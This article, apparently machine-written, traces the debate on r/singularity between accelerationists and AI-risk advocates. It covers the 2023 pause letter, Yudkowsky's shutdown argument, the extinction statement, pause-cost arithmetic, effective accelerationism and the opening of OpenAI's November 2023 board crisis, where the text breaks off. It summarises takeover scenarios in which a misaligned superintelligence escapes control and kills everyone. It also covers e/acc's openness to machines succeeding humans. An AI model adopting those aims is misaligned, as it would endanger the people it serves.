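# Doomers versus accelerationists on r/singularity

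## The forum and its two camps

r/singularity is a forum on Reddit, the American discussion site, about the technological singularity: a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. It had about a million members in mid-2023 and has about four million in 2026. Many of its users want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, and they want it soon. Others who post there think superintelligence could kill everyone. Since early 2023 the two groups have argued, often bitterly, over whether AI companies should slow down.

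### Votes, moderators and newcomers

Reddit has let users create their own boards, called subreddits, since January 2008, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Reddit*. r/singularity was created between then and 2013, the first year for which The Hive Index, a third-party directory, lists a membership figure in *About r/singularity*.

Anyone with an account can post links, pictures or text to a subreddit, comment on other people's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. The score is the number of upvotes minus downvotes. A post with a high score rises towards the top of its subreddit and may reach Reddit's front page, according to the Wikipedia mirror EncycloReader. Few people see a post with a low score, so a majority can bury an argument without anybody deleting it. Moderators, who are unpaid volunteers, can delete posts and comments, set the subreddit's rules, and ban people who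 break them. In 2024, r/singularity's posting rules were to stay on topic, start discussions, be respectful and not advertise, and none concerned users' opinions about AI.

For these reasons, an old thread is limited evidence of what the forum's members thought. A high score means that the people who voted that day liked the post, but most members never vote on any given thread.

The forum was small for years, gaining about 129,000 members from 2013 to 2021 by The Hive Index's rough figures. The listing has no figure for 2022, but it shows 1.6 million people joining r/singularity in 2023, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Partway through that surge, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, put the membership at over 955,000. If both sources are roughly right, more than four in five of those members had joined within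 the previous eighteen months or so. Most members were therefore newcomers during the fights of 2023, though longer-standing members may well have posted more than their share, which member counts can't show. ARRG's *how reddit grows*, a University of Alabama page, raises another weakness of member counts, which is that people unsubscribe when they dislike what they see, but a forum can also go quiet without annoying anyone.

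### A description that either camp could sign

In a copy of the forum's sidebar from about April 2024, the moderators describe a community that studies the creation of superintelligence and expects it soon. They say people should take "deliberate action" to ensure that the singularity benefits humanity. The wording is almost identical to the usual definition of singularitarianism, a movement whose name dates from 1991. Its followers think the singularity is likely and desirable, provided that someone guides it prudently.

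People who want superintelligence as fast as possible can agree with all of this description, since building superintelligence is a deliberate action, and so can people who want the laboratories to stop until they know how to control what they are building. The description excludes only people who doubt that superintelligence is coming at all.

### Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

Hope and fear about the singularity have a common origin. In March 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that within thirty years, by 2023, people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the abstract, he then asked whether anyone could avoid this and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive.

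The inventor Ray Kurzweil took up the hopeful side of the idea. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power to predict a singularity in 2045, the date repeated in r/singularity's sidebar. The statistician David Donoho, a critic of the idea, credits Kurzweil with planting it in the minds of intellectuals. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) gives Kurzweil's forecast as about 2030, after a 10<sup>14</sup>-fold increase in the computing power available to humanity. That is too early for Kurzweil's singularity but close to his separate forecast of 2029 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

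Eliezer Yudkowsky also started out on the hopeful side. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years he had come to think that such an AI would be dangerous unless somebody first solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The institute changed course accordingly and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

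Yudkowsky still worked with Kurzweil, and in 2006 the two of them and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference that the institute held every year until 2012. In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI where much of the later argument about alignment developed. A 2018 copy of r/singularity's sidebar links to both Kurzweil's website and LessWrong.

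Donoho sums up the alignment worry as the fear that AI will surpass people and then be cruel to them. He says "AI Doomers" expect a takeoff so fast that it overwhelms everyone before they understand what is happening. His description of the takeoff is fair to Yudkowsky, but the claim about cruelty is not, because Yudkowsky argues that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals would do harm simply by pursuing them. Donoho's better objection is that several of the steps from present-day AI to mass death are vague. That objection also applies to the optimists, who expect the same superintelligence to lead to immortality.

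### What users hoped for

Around December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, a user started a thread titled *when ai automates all the jobs what are you going to do*. (The date is inferred from the comments' ID numbers, and the surviving copy has no post score.) Most people who replied accepted the premise that AI would automate all jobs. One answer, with a score of 24, listed gaming three times. Asked for details, the same person wanted fully immersive virtual worlds that would adjust the plot to the player's excitement and stress (21). A user with health problems hoped for cures first, then travel, music and time with family, and basketball once ageing was reversible (15). Another planned to fly around space with an AI companion (9).

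Many of the others had modest wishes, such as to hike, draw, bake for their families or stay at home with their children, and two remembered the pandemic as a rather happy time. One user, in a comment with a score of 3, expected to be poor without some equity to live on. The thread is small and self-selecting, but it gives an idea of what an accelerationist stands to lose from delay: health, years of life, and freedom from compulsory work.

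Cures matter most in the argument because people die while waiting for them. *The costs of caution*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post that also ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the reasoning. If human researchers, unaided, might cure cancer in 2200, then AI systems able to do their work would have a good chance of curing it within years of arriving. On that assumption, delaying the AI by a year means another year of cancer deaths.

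There are two replies, and the first disputes the assumption. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies trained their language and image models on billions of real examples from the internet, but that no comparable data exists on the human body and how it ages, and that reading biology papers would not fill the gap. This is a good reason to doubt that cures would follow at once, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would follow at all, because a superintelligence could presumably help run the experiments that produce the data.

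In the second reply, a commenter under the Planned Obsolescence post said that medicine does not need AGI to cure cancer and that there is a middle ground between going "all in" and stopping AI development. If that is right, the choice between cures and caution is partly a false one. Accelerationists would then have to show that narrower AI tools cannot deliver the cures, or would deliver them much later.

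### The labels

On r/singularity, an accelerationist wants the world to build advanced AI as fast as possible. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is one organised form of this view that began on Twitter. The far right uses the word "accelerationist" in an unrelated sense. An AI-risk advocate argues that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and calls for caution.

That last term is neutral, and it is less common in heated threads than "doomer", a usually hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is a hostile label for anyone whom the speaker suspects of wanting slower AI development. People often use the two words together, but "doomer" refers to a forecast and "decel" to a policy. Someone who wants a pause because they put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent is a decel but hardly a doomer, while someone who thinks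 extinction is likely and resistance is pointless is a doomer but hardly a decel. "Decel" can also be used to exclude people from a board. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, another directory, includes a board of 125 members whose description opens with "No decels or neutrals allowed".

Although they trade insults, accelerationists and AI-risk advocates typically agree that superintelligence is possible, that it may arrive soon, and that it would change everything. Yudkowsky is closer to Kurzweil on these points than to an ordinary sceptic. The two camps disagree about whether anyone will solve alignment in time and how much risk the possible gains justify. A person can therefore expect superintelligence soon and share the forum's excitement about what it could do, but still be terrified of it.

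Other users fit neither label well. In an exchange on r/singularity from about January 2023 (again undated, and without scores), one user argued that nobody could prevent AGI. The user wrote that governments see it as vital to national security, so each would expect the others to ignore a ban, and that no society has ever halted innovation for good. An accelerationist might have argued the same, but this user concluded that people must therefore solve the control problem, another name for alignment. The user also worried that better tools would let individuals make dangerous superintelligences and viruses that governments could not contain.

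The opponent in that exchange asked whether Stephen Hawking, who had warned about AI, also counted as a Luddite. The opponent's complaint was partly about extinction but mostly about power, which they expected to snowball towards whichever AI or human stood at the top.

Some people think the industry oversells AI but still want governments to regulate it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a stereotype of this position, which it calls "Ethics". People who fit it care about bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers, reject recent AI hype as unjustified, and hold developers responsible for what they build. On r/singularity, such a person would look like a decel for wanting rules, but would agree with many accelerationists that talk of extinction is overblown.

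Bristow and colleagues wrote about a different quarrel, between Ethics and "Alignment", their name for the people who worry about uncontrollable AI. Accelerationists belong to neither side, which tends to support their main point that there are many more than two camps. They list questions that cut across the usual divide, such as whether AI companies' concentration of power is antidemocratic and whether AI models that anyone can download will pose a serious risk. They also warn that sorting people into exclusive groups makes destructive conflict more likely.

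The names for the forum's camps add to the confusion. According to *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, published in the newsletter The Lurk Report in May 2026, the forum's old fight was often framed as "accelerationists versus skeptics". But a sceptic may doubt either that AI will become powerful or that powerful AI will be safe, and these two groups have little in common.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, but no similar figures exist for the forum's users. ("P(doom)" is the probability that someone gives to an AI catastrophe.) In the survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements if everybody answered both questions. The answers did cluster, however, which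 gives some support to the two-camp picture. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who thought that people should never build AGI averaged 1.8.

### The mood in early 2023

The study by Qi and colleagues provides the best baseline for the forum itself. They used keywords such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "artificial intelligence" to gather 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, dated between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. r/singularity supplied 6,797 of these, from 2,674 authors. That is a fifth of the total, and nearly three times as many as r/technology, the next largest source.

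Comments on r/singularity were more often positive than negative, as were those on r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI. Comments were more often negative on r/technology, r/Futurology (a general forum about the future) and r/slatestarcodex (a forum with close ties to LessWrong). Qi and colleagues published these shares in a chart without percentages, so the size of r/singularity's positive lead is uncertain.

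They also found that technology forums scored higher than other forums on both positive and negative emotion, and they concluded that technology forums were more polarised. The scores came from software that counts emotional words, so a forum where everyone writes with more feeling would produce the same pattern as a forum that had split in two. The result therefore doesn't establish that r/singularity had two camps, even though the subreddit contributed 44 per cent of the comments in the technology group.

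The positive and negative labels are also imperfect. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, sorted the comments into positive, neutral and negative. Two researchers labelled a random 200 by hand, and the model scored an F1 of 0.7 against their agreed answers. (F1 combines how many of a model's labels are correct with how many true cases it finds; 1 is perfect.) Labels of this quality can distinguish a cheerful forum from a gloomy one if the difference is large, but they are less reliable for small differences.

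More importantly, the labels measure feeling about AI in general, not whether a commenter thought AI was dangerous or wanted it to arrive sooner. A user who loved GPT-4 but expected its successors to kill everyone could have been given any of the three labels. The collection period includes the public warnings of spring 2023, but Qi and colleagues did not break sentiment down by month, so their results don't show whether the warnings changed the forum's mood.

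## The warnings of spring 2023: the pause letter, Yudkowsky and the extinction statement

Three public warnings about AI appeared between late March and the end of May 2023. The pause letter, signed by researchers and business leaders, asked AI companies to stop training larger models for six months. Yudkowsky asked governments to stop such training indefinitely, by force if necessary. The extinction statement proposed no particular policy and said only that the risk of human extinction from AI deserved attention.

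The only record of r/singularity's reaction to these warnings is one branch of replies in a thread about the pause letter, so most of the objections below come from critics elsewhere.

### A pause at GPT-4

The first warning was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark. The letter is dated 22 March but became public around 29 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, the institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

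During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could go on, and companies could keep selling the products they already had.

Over 1,100 people had signed the pause letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. The count eventually passed 31,000. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before its release and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it.

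The letter promised a long "AI summer" in which everyone would enjoy the benefits of existing AI systems. But it also asked whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". A few months earlier, some r/singularity users had been looking forward to never working again, so the letter was treating one of their main hopes as a danger.

### One argument on r/singularity

A forum user posted *My case against the "Pause Giant AI Experiments" open letter* around the end of March, judging by the post's ID number. The surviving copy has no scores or comment count and includes only one branch of the replies.

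In that branch, one user had argued for prioritizing the lives AI could save. Another called this "a really facile take", because nobody can weigh those lives without knowing how many the technology might take. The first user answered that people already know an unusual amount about both the risks and the benefits. He or she argued that very good outcomes require little more than avoiding bottlenecks, which the field had arguably already passed, whereas Yudkowsky's position depends on a series of assumptions that earlier cases don't support. The user also asked whether investing in the field was really more dangerous than leaving corporations to develop it piecemeal.

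The critic replied with a long plea, in the voice of an AI language model, for people to shut it down and outlaw its return, but did not address either point. The branch ends with a third user's joke about the critic's username.

The critic was right that an unknown downside can't be ignored, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to say that a pause is worthwhile. The other user claimed to know enough to settle the matter but didn't name any of the doubtful assumptions, and neither of them gave a number.

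### "Shut it all down"

TIME published Yudkowsky's article on 29 March. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he said he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If somebody builds an AI much smarter than people by present methods, it will probably not do what its makers want or care about living things, because nobody knows how to instil that kind of caring.
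2. Such an AI need not hate people to kill them. It would have other uses for the atoms they are made of.
3. People would lose a conflict with it, much as the eleventh century would lose a war against the twenty-first.
4. They would get no second attempt, since nobody would be left to learn from the first.
5. Making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and no laboratory has a credible plan for doing it sooner.

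Yudkowsky concluded that the moratorium had to be worldwide and indefinite, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI, track every graphics processor sold, and set a cap, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone could use for training. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

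The last demand caused an uproar. Within two days Yudkowsky had added two replies to critics. Some had described his proposal as a call for "violence", and he answered that laws and treaties always rest on force, and that lawful force differs from unlawful force. Others had accused him of proposing nuclear strikes. He had not done so, and said he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, but he accepted the risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after a conventional strike on its data centre.

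The accusation that Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes was therefore false, but critics could fairly object that a strike on a country that never signed the treaty would be an act of war. Yudkowsky conceded that such a policy would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. Whether the policy could be justified depends almost entirely on the first four steps of his argument. Yudkowsky sees it as a last resort, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent will see it as a reckless threat of war.

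Yudkowsky's manner did not help his case. He called the accusation of violence "hysteria" and said the people making it should be ashamed. He also admitted that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan and that he expected everyone to die.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was among Yudkowsky's partial defenders. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*, he found Yudkowsky's position more consistent than that of the letter's signatories, many of whom agreed on little beyond the letter. One can accept that Yudkowsky's argument is consistent and still reject its premises.

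The only documented response to Yudkowsky on r/singularity from that week is the remark about his assumptions, an objection to his argument. There is no record of whether users also mocked his manner or his lack of formal credentials, or of who defended him.

### One sentence in May

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names the leading signatories as Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 names that day.

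The sentence proposes no policy, such as a pause, a law or a treaty, so Altman could sign it alongside people who wanted OpenAI to stop. Its organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise and, as the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains, to show how many experts took it seriously.

The list of signatories was awkward for accelerationists because it included the heads of two leading laboratories. Yudkowsky was easy to dismiss as an outsider, but these signatures made it much harder to claim that only outsiders worried. The list is weaker evidence for a pause, because people who agree that a risk deserves priority may disagree completely about how to reduce it.

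### Does delay cost lives?

The user who wanted to prioritize the lives that AI could save was making an argument similar to that of *The costs of caution*, that people die while they wait for cures. This justifies opposing a pause only if those deaths would outnumber the lives that the pause could be expected to save. Comparing the two numbers is simple arithmetic, but someone has to estimate them first.

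As an illustration, take round figures of 60 million deaths a year and 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose that a six-month pause delays the life-saving AI by exactly six months, and that this AI would have prevented every death. The pause then costs 30 million lives, which is an upper limit. On the other side, each percentage point that the pause takes off the chance of extinction saves 82 million lives on average. The two sides are equal when

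cut in extinction risk = (deaths per year × years of delay × share of deaths that AI would prevent) ÷ people alive.

With these figures, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points, to justify the maximum loss. A person who puts that chance at 5 per cent should favour the pause if it would bring the chance below about 4.63 per cent. For a person who puts it at 0.3 per cent, no pause of this length could justify the maximum loss, even if it removed the risk completely.

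The result depends a good deal on the assumptions. The table holds deaths and population constant throughout and includes a thirty-year delay, which is how long Yudkowsky thought safety research might take.

| Length of delay | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | all | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| 6 months | a tenth | 3 million | 0.037 points |
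| 30 years | all | 1.8 billion | 22 points |
| 30 years | a tenth | 180 million | 2.2 points |

If the pause does not reduce the risk at all, it never breaks even, because every death that AI would have prevented counts against it. This is a particular problem for Yudkowsky, who called six months better than nothing but also said there was no plan by which humanity would survive after a six-month moratorium. If people are nearly certain to die with or without the pause, it may not reduce the risk by even 0.37 points. His indefinite ban does far better by the same test. It would have to reduce the risk by 22 points to break even, which someone who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome can accept. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can't, at least if AI would prevent every death and only people now alive count.

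Cures from narrower AI tools would move the calculation towards the lower figures in the table. Yudkowsky was willing to consider one exception to his proposed ban for such tools, if developers trained them only on biology problems and without text from the internet, but he would have dropped the exception if it complicated matters.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread worry about AI, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). This differs from the usual comparison with Russian roulette, in which the player risks death for no gain, because everyone now alive will die anyway unless something changes. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares hold that if anyone builds such an AI, everyone dies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, highlights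 Bostrom's reply that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

His models also account for progress in safety research while people wait, a better quality of life afterwards, a preference for earlier benefits, and the possibility that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many settings of the models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

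This gives accelerationists most of what they want, but it also includes a pause, at a different point from the one in the 2023 letter. Researchers could use a late pause to study the system that worries them. But a company with a finished AGI would have more to gain from using it than OpenAI had from training a successor to GPT-4, which is a reason to distrust a late pause.

Bostrom's result depends on counting only the interests of people who already exist. If future generations count too, extinction would mean the loss of far more than 8.2 billion lives, and a tiny cut in the risk can justify a long delay. In his post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the paper leaves out important factors needed to decide which timeline is best overall. Its argument is therefore strong for someone who wants to live to see the singularity, but much weaker for someone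 whose chief concern is humanity's survival.

### Would anyone else stop?

A pause reduces the risk only if the people who might build something dangerous take part, and critics doubted that they would. In posts that Fortune reported on in March, Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, said a moratorium was unrealistic unless governments stepped in, and that government intervention would be anti-competitive. A user on r/singularity had made a similar point about bans in general that January, before the letter came out, arguing that every government would expect the others to cheat.

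The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that only a handful of developers could train a model larger than GPT-4, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It added that regulators could define the limit by the computation used in a training run, which most researchers regarded as a good proxy for a model's power. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

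The reply about catching up is reasonable, but if six months is too short for a rival to close the gap, it is probably also too short for researchers to solve alignment. The institute admitted that the work it wanted would take longer than six months, and hoped that the pause would build political will. A short pause is therefore the easiest to defend against the worry about rivals, but it does the least for safety. A pause long enough to matter needs something like Yudkowsky's treaty, under which governments would track chips and threaten airstrikes.

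No pause followed. Musk said in June that he had never thought anyone would agree to one, according to Fortune (2023). Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies either, and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". The outcome supports the critics' view of voluntary pauses, but it is much weaker evidence about compulsory ones, because no government imposed a moratorium.

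### Were the signatories holding back a competitor?

Another objection was about motive. On 30 March the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, accepted that the letter was right about several risks. But he argued that because GPT-4 was then the most powerful model, a ban on anything stronger would stop OpenAI from extending its lead while other companies, including some that employed signatories, improved their own products. The suspicion is easy to understand in Musk's case, since his foundation was a major donor to the institute, as Reuters noted, and he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that March.

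The objection justifies rejecting the pause only if most signatories shared this motive and a bad motive makes the proposal bad. The first premise is doubtful. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as Bengio and Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. More than 1,500 professors signed, and few of them can have had a competing model to sell. The second premise is false, because a rival's warning about a product can be accurate.

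The charge about motives is harder to sustain against the extinction statement, because Altman signed it and he ran the company that the pause would have held back. Critics therefore needed a different argument, that executives talk up extinction to attract investment and shape regulation in their favour. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians and philanthropists without the executives' interests also signed. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT produced both the investment and the worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake, but readers can check the argument without trusting him.

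### Can anyone test a prediction of doom?

Nobody would be alive to confirm Yudkowsky's claim if it came true, and as long as the world survives, he can say that the dangerous system has not arrived yet. A critic may conclude that policymakers should give his claim no weight. The r/singularity user who complained about assumptions unsupported by earlier cases made a milder version of this objection.

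The forecast rests on smaller claims, some of which people can test. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's long-running interview podcast. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and to beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the method covers only what they chose to say in public, but the result suggests that the disagreement is about more than temperament.

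Anyone can check the speed of progress as the years pass. It is harder to check whether people could recover from a failure, because Yudkowsky's claim is about the first system strong enough to defeat everyone, and successful recoveries from the mistakes of weaker systems provide little evidence about that case. He also wrote that the critical thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing. That may well be true, but it means he can't say in advance which observation would show him to be wrong.

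Critics can still challenge the reasoning before the evidence arrives. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* responds point by point to a podcast interview Yudkowsky gave shortly before the TIME article. It notes that optimists tended not to engage with the pessimists' specific arguments, and cites the economist Robin Hanson's explanation: small groups with strange beliefs develop a private vocabulary that outsiders seldom learn, so outsiders object that the belief is generally implausible instead.

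## Effective accelerationism and the OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

By 2023 some accelerationists had their own vocabulary, which came from Twitter. A user posting as "Beff Jezos" announced effective accelerationism there in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many AI-risk advocates. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding an AI hardware company, Extropic. The account had about 50,000 followers by then, according to the Forbes article quoted in *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a post on the discussion site The Motte.

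Effective accelerationism was little known outside the technology industry when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Many people then explained the dismissal in the movement's terms, as an attack by "decels" on a company they thought was moving too fast.

### Thermodynamics and markets

Verdon and a co-author who posts as "bayeslord" set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022 (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They start from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter supplied with outside energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy available to do work. In their account, life does this better than dead matter, and intelligent life and a civilisation of competing companies and states do it better still. They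 call capitalism a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards the organisations that make best use of them. They conclude that people should speed up the process until it reaches a "technocapital singularity".

Their case against regulation borrows a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher. In a simplified version, several types of organism, or company, each grow at a fixed rate *r*. The faster types make up a rising share of the total, so the average rate rises too, at a speed equal to the variance of the rates:

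d(average *r*)/dt = Var(*r*).

If half of an economy grows at 10 per cent a year and the other half does not grow, the average growth rate is 5 per cent and the variance is 0.0025. The average then starts to rise by a quarter of a percentage point a year. If every company grows at 5 per cent, the average does not change. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulators make everyone behave alike, which stops civilisation from adapting. They add that no regulator could understand such a chaotic system well enough to steer it.

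The theorem describes growth, which may or may not be good for anybody. A commenter under the *Notes* imagines a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. The *Notes* use that phrase approvingly. The commenter is right that a physical tendency is no reason to want its result. Variance helps only when failures are survivable. In the example, the stagnant companies shrink and the others carry on, but if one company's failure killed everyone, as Yudkowsky fears, no one would be left to adapt.

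The argument that regulators know too little is stronger, and economists have made versions of it since Friedrich Hayek. But it is also a problem for e/acc, because Jezos and bayeslord can't predict a good outcome if nobody can predict how the system will behave.

They also write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", arguing that minds will have to leave biological bodies to spread to the stars. They dismiss the worry that the resulting machines might not be conscious by claiming, without evidence, that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones.

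### Andreessen's manifesto and the forum's older hopes

The movement's best-known ally was the technology venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. His *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, puts Jezos's account first in a list of "patron saints" that also includes Kurzweil (Andreessen, 2023). In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and compared it to a creed. Andreessen keeps the movement's arguments about markets but omits those about thermodynamics. He names as enemies "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have some assurance that it is safe.

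The table compares both texts with what some r/singularity users wanted. Its second column is based on the forum's sidebar and the small December 2022 thread about life after jobs, so it can't represent all users.

| Question | r/singularity's older optimism | Jezos and bayeslord | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is progress for? | Health, long life and free time | A larger, smarter civilisation that captures more energy | Growth and material abundance |
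| What happens to work? | AI does it, and people enjoy themselves | No stated view | Jobs and wages keep growing |
| Who should guide AI? | People, by "deliberate action" to make sure humanity benefits | Competing companies, with little control from above | Free markets |
| What happens to human bodies? | Medicine cures them and reverses ageing | Minds eventually leave them behind | People stay in charge of their machines |

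The plainest conflict is over work. Many people in the December 2022 thread looked forward to life after jobs, but Andreessen thinks there will always be work because human wants are infinite. He also thinks a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything gains by specialising and trading. The principle implies that people would still have something to sell, but they might not earn enough to live on if machines did the same work for less than the cost of a person's food.

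Andreessen and many forum users agree, though, that delaying AI would do harm. He writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and calls these deaths "a form of murder". This is a harsher version of the argument about cures that one r/singularity user had made against the pause letter. Someone who wanted those cures quickly could support e/acc's policy without caring about entropy or free markets.

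### Did r/singularity adopt e/acc?

r/singularity got its enthusiasm from Kurzweil long before Verdon first tweeted on the subject, so e/acc can at most have added to it. The policy that the forum and e/acc share is therefore poor evidence that one influenced the other.

There is no record of when users began to write "decel" and "e/acc" on r/singularity, or of how many of them rejected the movement. In the exchange there from about January 2023, the insult for people who worried about AGI was still "Luddite". Outside the forum, the new words spread quickly that autumn. On 20 November, during the OpenAI crisis, TechCrunch published *Effective accelerationism, doomers, decels, and how to flaunt your AI priors*, which Bristow and colleagues cite. *Effective obfuscation*, from the newsletter Citation Needed, also dates e/acc's entry into the mainstream to the crisis, and according to Truthdig's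 *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the movement gained momentum from Altman's return. If the words spread on r/singularity at the same time, most of its users would have first seen them in late 2023 or later, but this is an inference.

People also pick up words more easily than doctrines. *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?*, a LessWrong post that tried to assess the theory, found that most discussion of it seemed to consist of memes on Twitter. Someone can learn "decel" from a meme without adopting the doctrine, which holds that markets should decide what gets built, and perhaps that machines may succeed people. The surviving r/singularity threads show little sign of either belief. As late as 2026, according to The Lurk Report, users turned a thread about basic income into an argument over ownership, so the forum had not simply accepted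 Andreessen's view that the market would provide.

Accelerationists elsewhere were selective about what they supported. In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", with the *d* standing for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things. He wanted fast progress in technologies that protect people and spread power around. In each of nine Twitter polls he ran, a majority preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by one group. The respondents were self-selected, but the results still fit badly with a simple split between people who want faster progress and people who want slower progress. In a later essay, *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Clarke sides with the accelerationists over the doomers "every time" but warns that their enthusiasm for progress at any cost strikes other people as unhinged.

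### Five days in November

The crisis was possible because a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, regardless of the effect on investors. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy.

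On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that this had hindered its work, but gave no examples. It made the technology chief, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned the same evening. When staff asked Sutskever whether this was a coup, he said they could call it that, but defended the firing as a way to protect OpenAI's mission. Know Your Meme's *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI* reproduces the board's announcement and most of that weekend's public statements.

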